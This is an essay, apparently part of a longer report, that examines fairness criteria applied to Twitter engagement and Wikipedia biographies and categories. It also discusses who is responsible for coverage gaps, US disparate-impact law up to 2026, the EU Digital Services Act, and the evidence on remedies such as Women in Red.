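It is 0 when everybody gets the same amount and approaches 1 when one person gets everything. As Ghosh and colleagues point out, it can change without any change in the gap between groups, and the gap can change without affecting it. Four people are enough to show this:

| | Views in group a | Views in group b | Gap between averages | Gini |
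|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40 and 30 | 20 and 10 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Two people swap | 40 and 10 | 30 and 20 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Each group shares equally | 35 and 35 | 15 and 15 | 20 | 0.20 |

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of inequality go together in practice, using posts from about 174,600 Twitter users whose accounts other researchers had matched to American voter records. For each day of 2021, they calculated how unequally likes and retweets were distributed among authors, and how far the averages differed by gender, race, age and political affiliation. Days with more overall inequality usually had larger gaps between groups. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two always rose and fell together, reached 0.61 for single characteristics and 0.78 for combinations such as race and political affiliation. It was weaker when the researchers compared only the best-off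 and worst-off groups, and not significant for political affiliation alone.

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a company could use overall inequality as a warning sign and avoid changes that increase it. But the daily correlation may arise simply because a post with a million likes raises both the day's Gini coefficient and the average for its author's group. The two measures would then move together even if no change to the feed could reduce both. They acknowledge that only an experiment could settle this. They measured likes and retweets, not views, so their figures combine how many people saw a post with how those people reacted. Users could choose between a curated feed and a chronological one, so the correlations are not specific to a system without recommendations.

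Even a reliable correlation would not show which group was behind. *Inequality and inequity in network-based ranking and recommendation algorithms* reports Gini coefficients of at least 0.6 in simulated networks, including some in which the minority had its fair share of high ranks. By contrast, the feed with 800 majority and 200 minority members has a Gini coefficient of only 0.05, because everyone within a group gets the same number of views and the groups are not very far apart. A company that monitored only this figure would see almost perfect equality, although every minority author gets 29% fewer views than every majority author.

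## Do the criteria reach the way people are described?

If an article describes a chemist mostly as somebody's wife, the harm is representational, and more attention does not help her. The group fairness criteria do not apply to this harm because they compare how often each group gets an outcome, and a description is not an outcome that a person either gets or doesn't get.

An analyst could invent an outcome, such as "the article does not mention a spouse", and compare its rate for women and men, but leaving out a spouse is not clearly favourable. Damadi points out that the biographies of Michelle Obama and of the husband of Theresa May, the former British prime minister, both have to discuss their spouses at length. Equal opportunity would also need a reference truth, which nobody has, for which articles ought to mention a spouse.

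Researchers usually pick words that express a stereotype and count them in texts about each group. Damadi infers from this practice that they expect a form of counterfactual fairness. If a person belonged to another group and nothing else about them were different, the description should not change in ways that match a stereotype:

description of (this life, as a woman's) = description of (this life, as a man's), apart from words such as "she"

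Simple word counts do not test whether descriptions meet a fairness criterion, because they reflect differences between women's and men's lives as well as differences in how they are described. *Wikigender* (2022), a machine-learning study of the opening summaries of English Wikipedia biographies, found more subjective adjectives in those of women. It also found that words about family were associated with women, and words about business and sports with men. The adjectives may well reflect how editors write, but the sports words could simply mean that more of the men were athletes.

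### Pairing similar people

In *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, Field, Park and colleagues (2022) tried to compare people with similar lives. They took 444,045 biographies of living people and paired each one from the group they were studying with the most similar one from outside it. For instance, an American actress might be paired with an American actor.

They measured similarity by categories, the labels that editors attach to an article, such as "American short story writers". Sharing a rare category counts for more than sharing a common one such as "Living people". Articles with many categories would still match almost anything, so the method divides each candidate's category weights by a number that grows slowly with the length of its list:

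divisor = 0.7 × 9.3 + 0.3 × number of categories

The average article has 9.3 categories. The divisor is 15.5 for a candidate with 30 categories and 8.0 for one with five, so the longer list is penalised about twice as heavily instead of six times. Field and colleagues then discarded pairs with fewer than two categories in common.

Matching changed the results for race. The comparison group was Americans whose articles had no label indicating that they were not white:

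| Biographies of | Length relative to all comparison articles | Length relative to matched articles |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 27% longer | 2% shorter (not significant) |
| Hispanic and Latino Americans | 37% longer | 1% shorter (not significant) |
| Asian Americans | 4% longer | 7% shorter |

For gender, matching removed general sports terms such as "season" and "League" from the words most typical of men's articles. "Husband" remained typical of women's articles, and "wife" became typical of men's. Neither word is evidence of bias, since most married people have a spouse of the opposite sex. It would be better to compare how often men's and women's articles mention a spouse.

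Articles about cisgender women (women who are not transgender) averaged 669 words, compared with 792 for the matched men. They were also available in fewer languages and had fewer edits, 126 on average against 147. Field and colleagues suggest that more attention from editors could narrow the gap. But the women's articles were also newer, averaging 111 months old against 129. Dividing average edits by average age gives 1.14 edits a month for both groups, so editors may have worked on both at the same pace but had less time to work on the women's. Among the state legislators, Damadi found that women's biographies were only 3% shorter than men's.

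The method covers only people who have a counterpart. About 40% of the women's biographies were dropped because they had no close enough match, and these probably include many women in occupations with few men. The method also takes the categories as given, so it cannot detect bias in how editors assign them. Two people with similar categories may still have led different lives, so Field and colleagues do not attribute every difference to the editors.

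Comparing languages helps with this last problem. In 912 pairs, both the African American and the matched person had an article in Spanish as well as English. The African Americans' articles were 20% shorter than their matches' articles in Spanish but not significantly different in length in English. The people are the same in both languages, so differences between their lives cannot explain why the gap appears only in Spanish.

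In other cases it is hard to say what the test requires. "Personal life" sections took up 7.3% of articles about transgender women and 1.9% of the matched articles about men. These sections often discuss gender identity, which Field and colleagues see as a possible sign of "othering", or marking people as departures from a norm. But a matched man has no transition to report. The counterfactual test detects the difference, but someone still has to judge whether the space is excessive.

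### Can a program tell whose biography it is?

Damadi tested how well a program could tell biographies of women from biographies of men, which should be difficult if editors described both alike. He converted each biography into 96 numbers that represent its meaning and trained a classifier to predict the subject's gender from them. The classifier was right for 90% of a random sample of 51,116 biographies, but for only 68% of biographies of American state legislators, whose articles are about equally common for women and men. He had also replaced words such as "she" and "wife" with neutral ones in the legislators' biographies, but he estimates that this changes accuracy by only two or three percentage points.

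Most of the drop therefore seems to come from comparing people with the same job, since an article about a footballer is easy to distinguish from one about a beauty queen, whoever writes them.

The difference that remains among the legislators is harder to judge, because Damadi does not state the mix of women and men in the test. Men are the subjects of 67.5% of the legislators' biographies. If the test had the same mix, a program that always answered "man" would be right 67.5% of the time, and a score of 68% would mean that the classifier had learned almost nothing. If the test had equal numbers of women and men, 68% would be well above chance.

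Two of Damadi's other results suggest that a difference does remain. A human expert read 75 legislators' biographies without names or gendered words and guessed the legislator's gender correctly for 69% of them. Forty of the biographies were of women, so always answering "woman" would have scored 53%. Damadi also averaged the 96 numbers for 522 women and 522 men and found a distance of 0.22 between the two averages, compared with 0.32 for people of all occupations. When he divided the same legislators into two groups at random 100,000 times, the distance was at least 0.22 only 173 times.

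The clues were mostly facts about people's lives. Working as a nanny or writing children's books suggested a woman, while military service or volunteering as a firefighter suggested a man. Damadi attributes these differences more to traditional gender roles than to any obvious bias in the writing. Removing such facts would make the classifier less accurate, but it would also make the encyclopedia worse.

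The accuracy with which a program can guess people's gender from their biographies is a poor measure of demeaning text. Suppose a sample has equal numbers of women and men, and one in 50 of the women's biographies contains a sexist remark, but the biographies are otherwise indistinguishable. A program that guessed "woman" when it found the remark and "man" otherwise would be right 51% of the time, barely better than chance. If every woman's biography instead mentioned, correctly, that she belonged to a women's caucus, a program could reach 100% without finding one unfair sentence.

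A narrower test could compare women and men who share a published fact. Suppose 100 women and 100 men in a legislature have children, as documented in the same kinds of published sources. If 60 of the women's articles mention the children and only 30 of the men's do, the gap can't be explained by more of the women being parents. This test is close to equal opportunity, except that it compares people who share a published fact rather than people who are equally qualified. It would not show whether 60% is too high or 30% too low, and it could not measure tone.

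### Novelists and women novelists

Wikipedia's categories describe people in a form that is easier to count. In 2013 the novelist Amanda Filipacchi noticed that editors had moved her biography from "American novelists" to a subcategory, "American female novelists". There was no subcategory for men, so they remained in "American novelists". After widespread criticism, editors created "American male novelists".

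The categorization clearly fails the counterfactual test, since a man who had written the same books would have stayed in the main category. It is less clear that anyone intended this. The blog post *journalists dont understand wikipedia sometimes* (2013) looked at three samples and saw no general movement to take women out of "novelists". Editors more often objected to labelling women writers as women at all. A comment on Dirk Riehle's blog adds that one person created the category and semi-automated tools let a single editor make such changes quickly. *Wikipedia and gendered categories* discusses a practical motive, that very long category pages are hard to use. If editors shorten them by moving people into subcategories, and only women have a subcategory, only women disappear from the main list.

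Wikipedia's rules allow categories for women as long as each woman also appears in a category for her profession that isn't based on gender. Damadi found that 18 of the 79 people listed under "Women chemists" could not be reached from "Chemists" in any other way. This case has a favourable outcome to count, because a chemist is better off if readers can find her under "Chemists" without going through a category for women. Every chemist merits that, so equal opportunity applies. The rate is 77% for the women on this list, while no man can be missed in this way because there is no category for male chemists. The rate for all women chemists on Wikipedia may be higher, since some are not on the list.

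Whether the label itself is demeaning is a separate question. Damadi counted 11,049 categories for women with no equivalent for men, and 4,355 for men with no equivalent for women. Nearly all of those 4,355 were in sport. He accepts that a women's category can draw attention to achievements in a field dominated by men, but objects to the more than 20 categories for women nurses, because nursing is mostly female. The Wikidata database lists 7,031 women and 574 men as nurses, about 12 to one. There are at least two categories for male nurses, so the categories may be roughly in proportion to the people, but that does not explain why nurses need to be sorted by gender.

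Warburton, Kemp and Frermann (2025), in *Scientists & Women Scientists*, found that Wikipedia's job categories tend to single out women in jobs that people think of as male, and men in jobs that people think of as female. By 2019, almost all of its categories for nationalities and ethnic groups came in matching pairs, one for women and one for men. This pairing increased most sharply in 2012, before the dispute over novelists. The Library of Congress's subject headings showed no comparable change over three decades. Warburton and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia's open editing made change easier, whereas the library has to approve each new heading.

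### Generating the categories automatically

Damadi proposes that software create these categories instead of editors. When a reader opened "Architects", the software would look up each architect's gender, religion, nationality and other attributes in Wikidata and build a subcategory for every value and combination of values. A Muslim woman would appear under architects, women architects, Muslim architects and Muslim women architects. Men would have their own category too. Damadi built an offline prototype with 88,939 biographies.

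Such a system passes the counterfactual test by design, because changing a person's recorded gender would change only the labels that mention gender. *Assessing knowledge organization systems from a gender perspective* also concludes that Wikidata may solve Wikipedia's problems with categories.

The weak point is the data on gender and ethnicity. *Do you care about my gender?* describes how Wikidata's community began with a narrow, binary view of gender and added gender data automatically on a large scale. Ethnicity may be a bigger problem, because Field and colleagues found that Wikipedia's editors rarely label anyone as white. Barack Obama, for example, was in the category "African American United States senators", while George W. Bush was in "Governors of Texas". If volunteers fill in Wikidata just as selectively, the software will produce a category for Black musicians and leave most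 white musicians unlabelled.

Even with complete data, labelling everyone has drawbacks. Wikipedia's editors deleted "Jewish mathematicians" because, as one put it, "There is no Jewish way of doing mathematics". A system that labelled everyone automatically would bring that category back, alongside one for Christian mathematicians. The opposite policy is to label nobody. According to *women of category*, a study of how Wikipedia and Wikidata organise knowledge, a Wikipedia community that rejected categories by gender put a search tool on some pages instead. Both policies treat women and men alike, so the counterfactual test does not favour either. The choice depends on whether being easy to find as a woman chemist is worth being labelled as one.

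### Adding facts about writers

More complete data can also make the numbers less equal. *WikiBias* (Stranisci, Lai and colleagues) studied 105,951 writers with English Wikipedia articles. Wikidata recorded few links between these writers and other people, and most were family ties, so a program searched the articles for sentences linking a writer to another person through an event, such as a marriage or an interview. Human checkers judged 84.5% of a sample of the results correct.

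"Non-Western" here covers most writers born in poorer former colonies, as well as ethnic minorities in Western countries. The averages leave out writers with no links:

| Writers | Share of all links, before | After | Average links per writer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western men | 65.1% | 67.7% | 2.3 | 33.1 |
| Non-Western men | 6.3% | 8.2% | 2.1 | 25.0 |
| Western women | 25.6% | 20.5% | 2.1 | 23.8 |
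| Non-Western women | 2.7% | 3.0% | 1.9 | 22.0 |

Non-Western writers' share of the links rose from 9% to 11.2%, but women's fell from 28.3% to 23.5%. Women are about 28% of the writers whose gender is known, so their share started out proportionate and ended up below that. Every group still gained many links. The proportion of Western women with at least one link rose from 30% to 83%, slightly above the 81% for Western men. Whether women became worse off relative to others therefore depends on whether we measure their share of the links or how many of them have at least one.

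The new links also described women differently. In Wikidata, the five most common links for Western women all concerned private life: spouse, child, sibling, relative and unmarried partner. After the new links were added, the top five included "wrote" and "published", although "married" came first. For Western men, "wrote" came first and "married" fourth.

Some of that remaining difference may come from the method. The program recorded an event only if the other person was in its database of people listed in Wikidata. If women writers more often married somebody well known, the program would record more of their marriages even if articles about men mentioned marriage just as often. The shift towards work still improves how the data portray women, and it came from the same added links that reduced women's share of the total.

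## Who has to act when a disparity is found?

A bank whose lending program refuses too many qualified women can retrain the program or stop using it. If it does neither, its customers know whom to blame. But a chemist without a Wikipedia biography usually has nobody to complain to, because everyone who might have written one was busy with something else, and nobody decided to leave her out.

Responsibility for such a gap could fall on the volunteers who choose their own subjects, on the community that writes the rules, or on the Wikimedia Foundation, which employs most of the engineers who maintain the software.

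### What volunteers owe

Wikipedia's editors are unpaid and can stop whenever they like. A man who spends his evenings writing about railway stations has not wronged the chemists he doesn't write about, since he had no duty to write anything. It is hard to see how writing about stations could create a duty to write about chemists. The same is true of every other editor, so a gap in coverage that results entirely from such choices seems to be nobody's fault.

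A quota would also be a clumsy remedy. An editor could meet it just by writing fewer biographies of men, and one who disliked it could stop editing.

This argument applies to people who write, but not to people who judge others' work. An editor who rejects a draft or nominates an article for deletion is using power over someone else's work. Nobody has to take on these jobs, but whoever does should apply the same standard to everyone, just as a volunteer referee should. Individual editors can therefore be at fault if a review or a deletion debate violates equal opportunity. However, most of the gap in biographies arises when people choose what to write, which is where the individual duty is weakest.

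The political philosopher Iris Marion Young discussed this kind of injustice in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Her example is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her apartment because a developer has bought the building. Sandy can't afford to live near her job. When she finds a place further away, the landlord wants a deposit of three months' rent, which she doesn't have. Everyone she deals with obeys the law and behaves decently, yet she may end up homeless.

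Young thought blame was the wrong response to such cases. People who take part in the process share a responsibility to change it, which they can only do together. How much each person should do depends on their power, privileges, interest in change and ability to organise with others. On this view, the railway enthusiast can keep his hobby, but he should perhaps support a better rule when other editors propose one.

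The weakness of Young's view is that people can easily leave a shared duty of no fixed size to others. Young also assigns part of the work to people with an interest in change, so women may end up doing much of the repair themselves.

### Rules and software as collective choices

Ford and Wajcman (2017) argue in *'Anyone can edit', not everyone does* that Wikipedia's language of freedom makes it easy to dismiss the gender gap as a matter of preference. Editors choose their subjects within rules and software that other people designed and could have designed differently.

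One example is the rule that articles must rely on published sources. Some Wikipedians interviewed local experts in India, Malaysia and South Africa about subjects that online sources hardly covered, and tried to cite the interviews. Most editors in the debate on English Wikipedia opposed this because nobody could check the information independently. The software also reflects choices. Ford and Wajcman mention biography templates that offer only "male" and "female", and an editing page full of brackets and code. When the Foundation tried to make editing simpler, many long-standing users resisted.

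Ford and Wajcman show that these arrangements are choices, but not how much of the gap each one causes. A rule is not wrong just because people chose it. The rule on sources, for example, protects readers from invented claims, which is important for an encyclopedia that anyone can edit. The people who maintain a rule should therefore be able to justify it, including to those it leaves out.

It is less clear who those people are. "The community" means whoever joins a debate, and Ford and Wajcman cite research showing that a fairly small number of long-standing users manage most deletions. They also say that women make up under 10% of editors. The people most likely to want a different rule therefore have little say in it, so "let the community decide" is a weaker answer than it would be if the editors were representative of the readers.

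The Foundation has clearer powers, at least over software, and it has accepted some responsibility. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (Hill and Shaw, 2020) reports that the Foundation and the community made the gender gap a strategic priority after a 2008 survey suggested that more than 80% of editors were men. The Foundation wanted women to make up 25% of participants by 2015, but in 2014 Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales admitted that it had "completely failed".

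That failure shows that the Foundation can redesign an editing page but cannot make anyone edit. Even reasonable interventions may not work. Hill and Shaw report that their attempt to welcome newcomers, using methods that had long succeeded in traditional organisations, seemed to have little effect on whether the newcomers stayed.

The Wikimedia Foundation can also measure gaps that it cannot close. *A Taxonomy of Knowledge Gaps for Wikimedia Projects (Second Draft)* (2020), by the Foundation's researchers, defines a knowledge gap as a disparity in coverage or participation. This definition does not depend on who deserves coverage, so it is closer to demographic parity than to equal opportunity.

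### Decisions by many hands in American law

Employment lawyers have long dealt with inequalities that no single person decided on. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination at work, including disparate impact. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a briefing by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, describes this as disproportionate harm to a protected group from a neutral employment practice. The classic example is the diploma requirement in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The courts have had to answer many of the same questions that disparities on Wikipedia raise, although Title VII does not govern whom Wikipedia writes about.

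Since 1991, section 703(k) of Title VII has required plaintiffs to identify the particular practice, such as a test, that causes a disparity. But if the elements of the decision process "are not capable of separation for analysis", a court may treat the whole process as one practice. This exception could apply to a committee that combines test scores, interviews and references into a single verdict and keeps no record of how it did so.

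Studying each step separately resembles the general rule, while treating a snapshot of Wikipedia as one set of decisions resembles the exception. Wikipedia's deletions would fall under the general rule because public logs record them. The exception better fits the choice of which subjects to write about, because that choice leaves hardly any record.

Once a plaintiff has shown a disparity, the employer can defend the practice by showing that the business needs it. The plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that meets the same need with less disparity. Wikipedia's editors could examine the notability rule in the same way. Using forgotten collections of biographies, for example, would allow articles about more women while still giving every article reliable sources. Nobody would have to prove that any editor was prejudiced or insist that half of the articles be about women.

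In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court considered whether fair overall results excuse an unfair step in a selection process. Candidates for promotion in a state welfare department first had to pass a written test.

| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) |
| Received a promotion | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) |

Connecticut argued that its "bottom line" was fair because Black candidates had the higher promotion rate overall. The court rejected this defence five to four. The majority reasoned that the law protects individuals, and that a Black employee who failed the test gains nothing when the state promotes another Black employee. The state could still try to show that the test was related to the job. The dissenters replied that disparate impact concerns how a group fares, so the group's overall result should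 count.

The same disagreement arises over deletion on Wikipedia. Editors nominate women's biographies for deletion more readily than men's, but delete a smaller share of the women's biographies they nominate. On the majority's reasoning, the lower deletion rate does not excuse the higher nomination rate, because a woman whose biography was wrongly deleted gains nothing when another woman's is kept. The group fairness criteria are closer to the dissent, because each compares rates, and two groups can have equal rates even if individuals in both were treated unjustly. An analyst who accepts the majority's reasoning would have to apply the criteria to every step and could not let the result at one step offset a disparity at another.

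In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), a few employees sued Wal-Mart on behalf of about 1.5 million women. The company left most pay and promotion decisions to local managers, and women held about 70% of its hourly jobs but only 33% of management jobs. A majority of the Supreme Court ruled that the women could not sue as a single class because nothing connected the reasons for so many separate decisions. The court did not decide whether Wal-Mart had discriminated, and it accepted that plaintiffs can sometimes challenge a system that leaves decisions to managers' discretion. Four justices thought the women did have enough in common, because giving managers so much freedom without formal standards could itself be the discriminatory practice.

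Wikipedia's editors are even less coordinated than the managers in Wal-Mart v. Dukes. By the majority's reasoning in that case, the editors' choices of subject have too little in common to count as one practice. The notability rule is different, because the same text applies to every deletion debate. By the dissenters' reasoning, letting a mostly male group write about whatever it likes is also a policy, and whoever maintains it should answer for its results. If so, an editor who writes about railways is not to blame, but the people who run the platform still have to consider whether they could organise the work differently.

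### Disparate impact since April 2025

The US government has since turned against this approach. An executive order of April 2025 announced a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a report by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw. According to HR Dive, the order gave the attorney general and the head of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, 45 days to review pending cases.

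In September 2025 the EEOC told its offices to close all investigations of disparate-impact complaints by the end of the month. Seyfarth Shaw explains that people whose complaints rested only on disparate impact received letters allowing them to sue on their own. A former Amazon driver who said delivery quotas effectively denied her bathroom breaks sued the commission for dropping her case. DCI Consulting's *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan* describes a new plan, adopted in June 2026, that prioritises intentional discrimination.

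The same month, the Justice Department published an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the opinion would limit liability to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Under that standard, a gap that nobody intended would almost always be lawful. Plaintiffs would also have to show that the practice they challenge caused the disparity, and that other practices or outside factors did not. This would be very difficult where a dozen people each contribute a little.

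The department's objection resembles the common complaint that demographic parity makes people aim for matching percentages. The opinion calls the EEOC's approach a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate". Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that the department has misdescribed how the standard of proof works, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They seem to be right that the law does not require equal percentages, since an employer can keep a practice that it can justify. But the department has a point about incentives, because an employer unsure of winning in court may find it cheaper to match the percentages.

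The opinion has not changed the statute and binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green. Private lawsuits and state-law claims can continue, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines for review. Employees can therefore still bring these cases, including under the exception for inseparable processes, but can no longer expect much help from the EEOC.

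### Wikipedia under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act avoids having to find a decision-maker by placing duties on whoever operates a platform. *Policies and risk mitigation measures on election disinformation by Wikipedia*, from the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR), explains that the European Commission designated Wikipedia a "very large online platform" and addressed its decision to the Wikimedia Foundation, as the site's sole operator. The Foundation must assess "systemic risks" every year, take measures against them and pay for an independent audit.

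These risks include threats to fundamental rights. Creatives Unite's *First DSA Report Points to Key Systemic Risks on Large Online Platforms* (2025) lists non-discrimination among the rights at issue. According to IViR, the Foundation assesses risks that stem from Wikipedia's design, functioning or use. "Use" could cover what volunteers choose to write about, so a gap in coverage could count as one of these risks even if no one decided to create it.

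The Foundation's first assessment gave priority to risks other than content gaps. It identified 11 risks, and Bri, HaeB and colleagues (2024), in *Responsibilities and liabilities as a "Very Large Online Platform"*, report that disinformation and harassment were the immediate ones. Two of the 11 concern disinformation, one about elections and the other about history and geography. Both are risks that someone will insert misleading material, whereas the chemist's problem is that material is missing.

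The Foundation's method helps explain this order. It selects risks that are severe, probable and specific to Wikipedia in the EU, then rates how likely each is and how much damage it would do after existing safeguards. The gender gap in biographies already exists, but it harms each person much less than a false report about a polling station might. Newspapers and universities also share the blame for it. The gap could therefore rank low even if the Foundation took it seriously elsewhere. Harassment may contribute to the gap, because hostility can drive women away from editing. Reducing harassment might therefore improve coverage of women, though that would depend on whether the women who stayed wrote about women.

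The auditors rated the Foundation's risk assessment and its measures "positive with comments". They examined only the Foundation's own actions, not those of volunteers. This is a sensible way to audit an organisation, but it means Wikipedia could pass every year even if women's share of biographies stayed at 20%. The Foundation also says it prefers to give volunteers tools and training rather than impose changes to their content policies.

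Individuals have even fewer options. The act lets people take some moderation disputes to an outside body such as ADR Center, but only the Foundation's decisions qualify, according to ADR Center's page *ODS Service*, so a chemist cannot appeal there if volunteers delete her biography.

The act requires the operator to look for risks and respond to them, but it does not require any of the group fairness criteria to hold. Its usefulness for content gaps therefore depends on what the operator measures. Open Terms Archive's *DSA Systemic Risks Reports Archive* lists Wikipedia reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The Foundation could use these reports to publish, for example, the share of women and men on a fixed list of European prizewinners who have articles. This would test equal opportunity every year without requiring the Foundation to tell volunteers what to write.

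### What the remedies have achieved

The possible remedies serve different criteria, and different people would have to carry them out:

| Remedy | Who can act | Criterion it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Write about notable women who lack articles | Volunteers | Equal opportunity |
| Add links to women's biographies | Volunteers | Demographic parity in readers' attention |
| Suggest more women's biographies to editors | Whoever runs the tool | Demographic parity in editors' attention |
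| Accept more kinds of source | The community | Equal opportunity, with a less biased reference truth |
| Tighten rules that admit obscure men | The community | Equalized odds |
| Hide who wrote a draft | The community and the Foundation | Equal opportunity for contributors |
| Flag damaging edits, whoever made them | The Foundation | Conditional statistical parity |

Campaigns have the most evidence behind them. Wikipedia's WikiProject Women in Red keeps hundreds of lists of women who lack articles, some compiled from reference books and others from databases. Volunteers start with these women, who are probably notable, and write the missing articles, which comes close to applying equal opportunity directly. The new articles also raise women's share of all biographies, but only slowly.

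Between January 2018 and the end of 2025, the number of women's biographies on English Wikipedia grew by about 165,000. If women had made up 17.4% of the new biographies, as they did of those that existed at the start, the increase would have been about 104,000. The difference of 61,000 does not measure the project's effect, because many of the articles came from people with no connection to it, and some of its members would have written about women anyway.

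The figures for American biologists are better evidence, because editors affiliated with Women in Red wrote enough of the articles to reverse the gap, but other people might have written some of those articles anyway. Women in Red could run a cleaner test by publishing a random half of a new list and holding back the rest for a year. The difference in how many women from each half gained articles would show the effect of publishing the list.

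In a 2022 study of two other feminist campaigns, Isabelle Langrock and Sandra González-Bailón found that the campaigns' biographies drew many views but were still harder to reach through links than men's, which suggests that new articles are only part of the remedy. The biographies may have drawn many views partly because a campaign has good reason to begin with well-known women. The shortage of links is easier to interpret, and volunteers can correct it without writing new biographies. Editors also seem willing to work on women's biographies when a tool suggests them, judging by the SuggestBot experiment.

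Changes to the notability rules are harder to evaluate because they affect everyone at once. Early in 2022, English Wikipedia's editors abolished rules that had presumed athletes notable merely for taking part in certain competitions. Most athletes with biographies are men, so the change might have been expected to raise women's share of new articles. Women in Red's figures for the years before and after are consistent with this:

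| Growth in biographies | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 23,817 | 16,824 |
| Everyone else | 63,573 | 39,019 |
| Women's share | 27.3% | 30.1% |

Women's share of the growth rose by almost three percentage points, but only because growth fell even more for everyone else. About 7,000 fewer women gained articles than in the previous year. The new rule may not be the cause, since other things also changed between the two years and the figures don't separate athletes from other people. If it was, editors brought women's share closer to parity mostly by writing fewer articles. They might defend this under equalized odds by arguing that many of the missing articles would have been about men who were not notable. Someone who judges the encyclopedia by how many women it covers would see a loss.

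Hiding group signals works only if decision-makers were using them. Concealing names might help women on GitHub, where men did better among outsiders whose gender was identifiable. But hiding defendants' race from crowd workers made little difference to the workers' errors. Hiding names would also have done little for the Black applicants in the experiment with hiring managers, because it would not have added anything to their CVs.

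Wikipedia could easily hide the author's name from a draft reviewer. Hiding the gender of the person the draft is about would be harder, since a reviewer has to check sources that give her name. Hiding the author's name would also make it harder for reviewers to spot people who repeatedly write advertisements. A community could first try the change on a random sample of drafts, then compare the acceptance rates and the number of bad articles that got through.
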